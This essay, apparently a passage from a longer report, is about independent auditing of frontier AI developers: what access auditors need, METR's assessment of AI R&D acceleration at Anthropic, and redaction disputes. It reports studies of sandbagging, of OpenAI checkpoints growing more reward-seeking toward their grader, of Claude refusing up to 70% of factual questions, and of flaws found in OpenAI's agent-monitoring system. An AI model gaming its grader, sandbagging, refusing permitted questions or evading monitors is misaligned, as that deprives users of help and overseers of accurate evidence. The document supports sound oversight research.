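The list shows which techniques deeper access makes possible, but it doesn't measure how much they improve auditors' results. In AuditBench, white-box tools sometimes lowered the success rate, which complicates the case for deeper access. Fine-tuning did somewhat better in the UK sandbagging game, where it exposed a sandbagger that the blue team had missed.

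Google took the opposite position in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over the draft AI Act. It claimed that other methods, such as testing inputs and outputs, would always be better for verifying a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The claim is plausible for performance on a known task, since a hospital that wants to know how often a program misses tumours should test it on scans, but it is much less plausible for detecting a backdoor.

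### Leaks, trade secrets and cost

Developers worry that auditors will leak their models or methods. Stolen weights could help people misuse a model, and leaked training methods could help competitors. Casper and colleagues suspect that developers also fear the bad publicity or lawsuits that could follow if an audit revealed poor performance or careless risk management.

Casper and colleagues propose several safeguards. A developer can let auditors run white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on its own servers. Auditors can also develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one, or they can work at the developer's offices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's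 own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

An auditor can sometimes work out a model's weights even if they stay on the developer's servers. For example, if an interface returned both a neuron's activation a and the product w × a, the auditor could divide the product by a to recover the weight w. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which developers can object to particular requests and somebody rules on the objection.

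Their paper contains little about cost, but a recent assessment gives some idea of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Studying one question at one company therefore took roughly half a year of one person's work, plus the time of the Anthropic employees who gave about fifteen interviews. A company of Anthropic's size can easily afford this, but finding enough qualified people may be harder.

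### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The result of those eleven weeks was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. The assessment covers how fast Anthropic's models are improving and how much of the speed-up comes from AI doing part of the research.

The assessors saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures on computing power, headcount and AI use, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that they neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. Their access was therefore outside-the-box, and none of the findings depended on reading weights or activations.

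Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

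The figure is a ratio, so it also depends on the earlier rate of progress. Suppose the index rose 16 points in the past year. If it had been rising 8 points a year before that, the rate has doubled, but if that period was unusually slow and 10 points a year was normal, the rate has risen only 1.6-fold. METR got a ratio of 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and it offers more than one explanation for the difference.

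Access to internal scores mainly helped clarify the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who sees only released models can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of newer internal models make that argument hard to defend. Including those scores raised the estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9, a small change compared with the uncertainty. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the others.

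METR's finding about causes also depended on internal data. Figures on training compute let METR confidently rule out faster growth in compute as the explanation. Its estimate that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration is much weaker, because it is a subjective judgement and Anthropic's staff disagreed. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, since an engineer can prepare ten experiments in a day and still wait weeks for the computers to run them.

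### Evidence that readers cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted this information because it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

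Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be right, but METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. A second team with the same evidence might have reached a different estimate. Readers can't check this without seeing the redacted evidence, and METR acknowledges that they have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

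Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary. Details of how to speed up AI research are probably valuable to competitors, and sceptical readers would most want to see them for the same reason. One option is to show the evidence to another party that is not a competitor. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that Congress subpoena it.

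### The August risk report

METR reached a firmer conclusion by comparing Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with the private version. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic considered this more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

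The public wording understated the acceleration and left out a doubt that the company had put in writing, though it was not false. Testing through the public interface could not have revealed the understatement or the omission. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones.

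An earlier review shows that inside access can also expose flaws in an argument whose conclusion is right. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey, and found that the company's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The survey was not public, so an ordinary reader could hardly have noticed the error. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it accepted it because of later evidence, some of it public, that the model could not automate research in key fields.

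Some reviews of this kind involve less access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers with this level of access can judge only whether the report's conclusions follow from its figures, so someone else has to check the figures.

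### Inside OpenAI's training and monitoring

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader, the program or person that scores its answers during training. The assessment needed access to an OpenAI model itself at several points in its training. Most of the team works at Apollo Research and the rest at OpenAI.

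Ordinary tests can't distinguish a model whose goal is to do the task well from one whose goal is a high score, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work. The researchers compare this with a well-known game-playing agent whose reward was a coin at the right-hand end of every level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and nobody could tell until someone moved the coin.

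The researchers could not move anything so simple, so they changed what the model believed about its grader:

1. Take a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training.
2. Train it on invented documents according to which the grader rewards one behaviour while users or developers want another.
3. Give it tasks where the two conflict, and count how often it does what each party prefers.
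4. Repeat this with checkpoints from other stages of the same run.

One outside assessment used a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. This finding required access to the checkpoints and the ability to fine-tune the model. A customer sees only the finished model, after safety training, so they cannot tell whether a tendency grew during reinforcement learning or was there from the start.

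The method assumes that training on invented documents changes the model's beliefs. Earlier work supports this for plausible claims. The larger limitation is that the trend comes from one run of o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. Other runs may go differently, and no outsider can repeat the experiment on o3 without OpenAI's help.

In another exercise, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood up to and including 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this.

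### Two companies test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models through their ordinary developer interfaces and published the results that August. The companies relaxed some outer safeguards for the tests but did not share weights or training data. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own reasoning models refused less and made more false statements.

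These findings are about the models' behaviour, and black-box access was enough to establish them. Each company ran tests that the other had not designed, which seems to have mattered more than the depth of access. Comparisons between the companies' models were less reliable because each company knew its own models far better than the other's.

Anthropic's good result for o3 is compatible with the later finding about reward-seeking. The released model had received safety training that the checkpoints lacked, and Anthropic's tests could not have shown whether a model behaved well because it expected a grader to approve. The reason may not matter to a user who only wants to know how o3 treats customers, but it matters a great deal to anyone predicting what o3 would do where it expects no grader.

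### Access on the developer's terms

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The evaluators are supposed to see that material and report what they conclude from it.

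SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

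The point about authority seems right. During the assessment of research speed, Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. Halfway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is harder to judge. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. But METR also publicly contradicted Anthropic's account of its own progress, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do.

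*METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, backlist's entry on a news aggregator, describes an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose.

These are a handful of cases, most of them by one organisation and all at companies that agreed to take part. Companies with more to hide are presumably less likely to agree, so the results are weak evidence about the rest of the industry. AuditBench compared investigators with different access, but no one has done the same with two teams assessing one company. The cases show that some findings required particular kinds of access, but not how often deeper access changes an auditor's conclusion.

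### Grades of assurance, and what the rules require

An auditor's finding of no problems means little unless readers know what the auditor could see. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their access and methods in every audit. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which the nonprofit institute AVERI published in January 2026, proposes a scale for this disclosure with four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors examine particular systems for a limited time at the lower levels, and at the highest they continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

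METR's assessments would presumably fall well below the top, because the company supplied the records and METR had little means of discovering whether any were left out or altered. METR said that the practices it used in an earlier review, its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), would not withstand a developer who tried to game them. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts for that review, so METR could judge the redactions but not whether the original was complete.

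The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest among current rules in specifying access. Companies that sign it promise to have independent outside evaluators assess models that could pose systemic risks, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The code also calls for some outside evaluators to receive free access to the most capable versions, to versions with the fewest safeguards, and to the models' written reasoning. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act itself is binding and lets the European Commission request access to such a model, including its source code, for an evaluation.

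In the United States, the commitments are voluntary so far. Six companies have agreed under the White House accord of September 2026 to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported this month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

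Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. If experts' judgements stay private, other researchers cannot criticise the methods behind them, and the field cannot use them to develop standards. FIPA's sincerity condition had a similar problem, because the standard did not define belief.

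The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would address the problem of revocable access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes the draft in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Until it or a similar bill becomes law, American developers can usually decline to answer an evaluator's questions.
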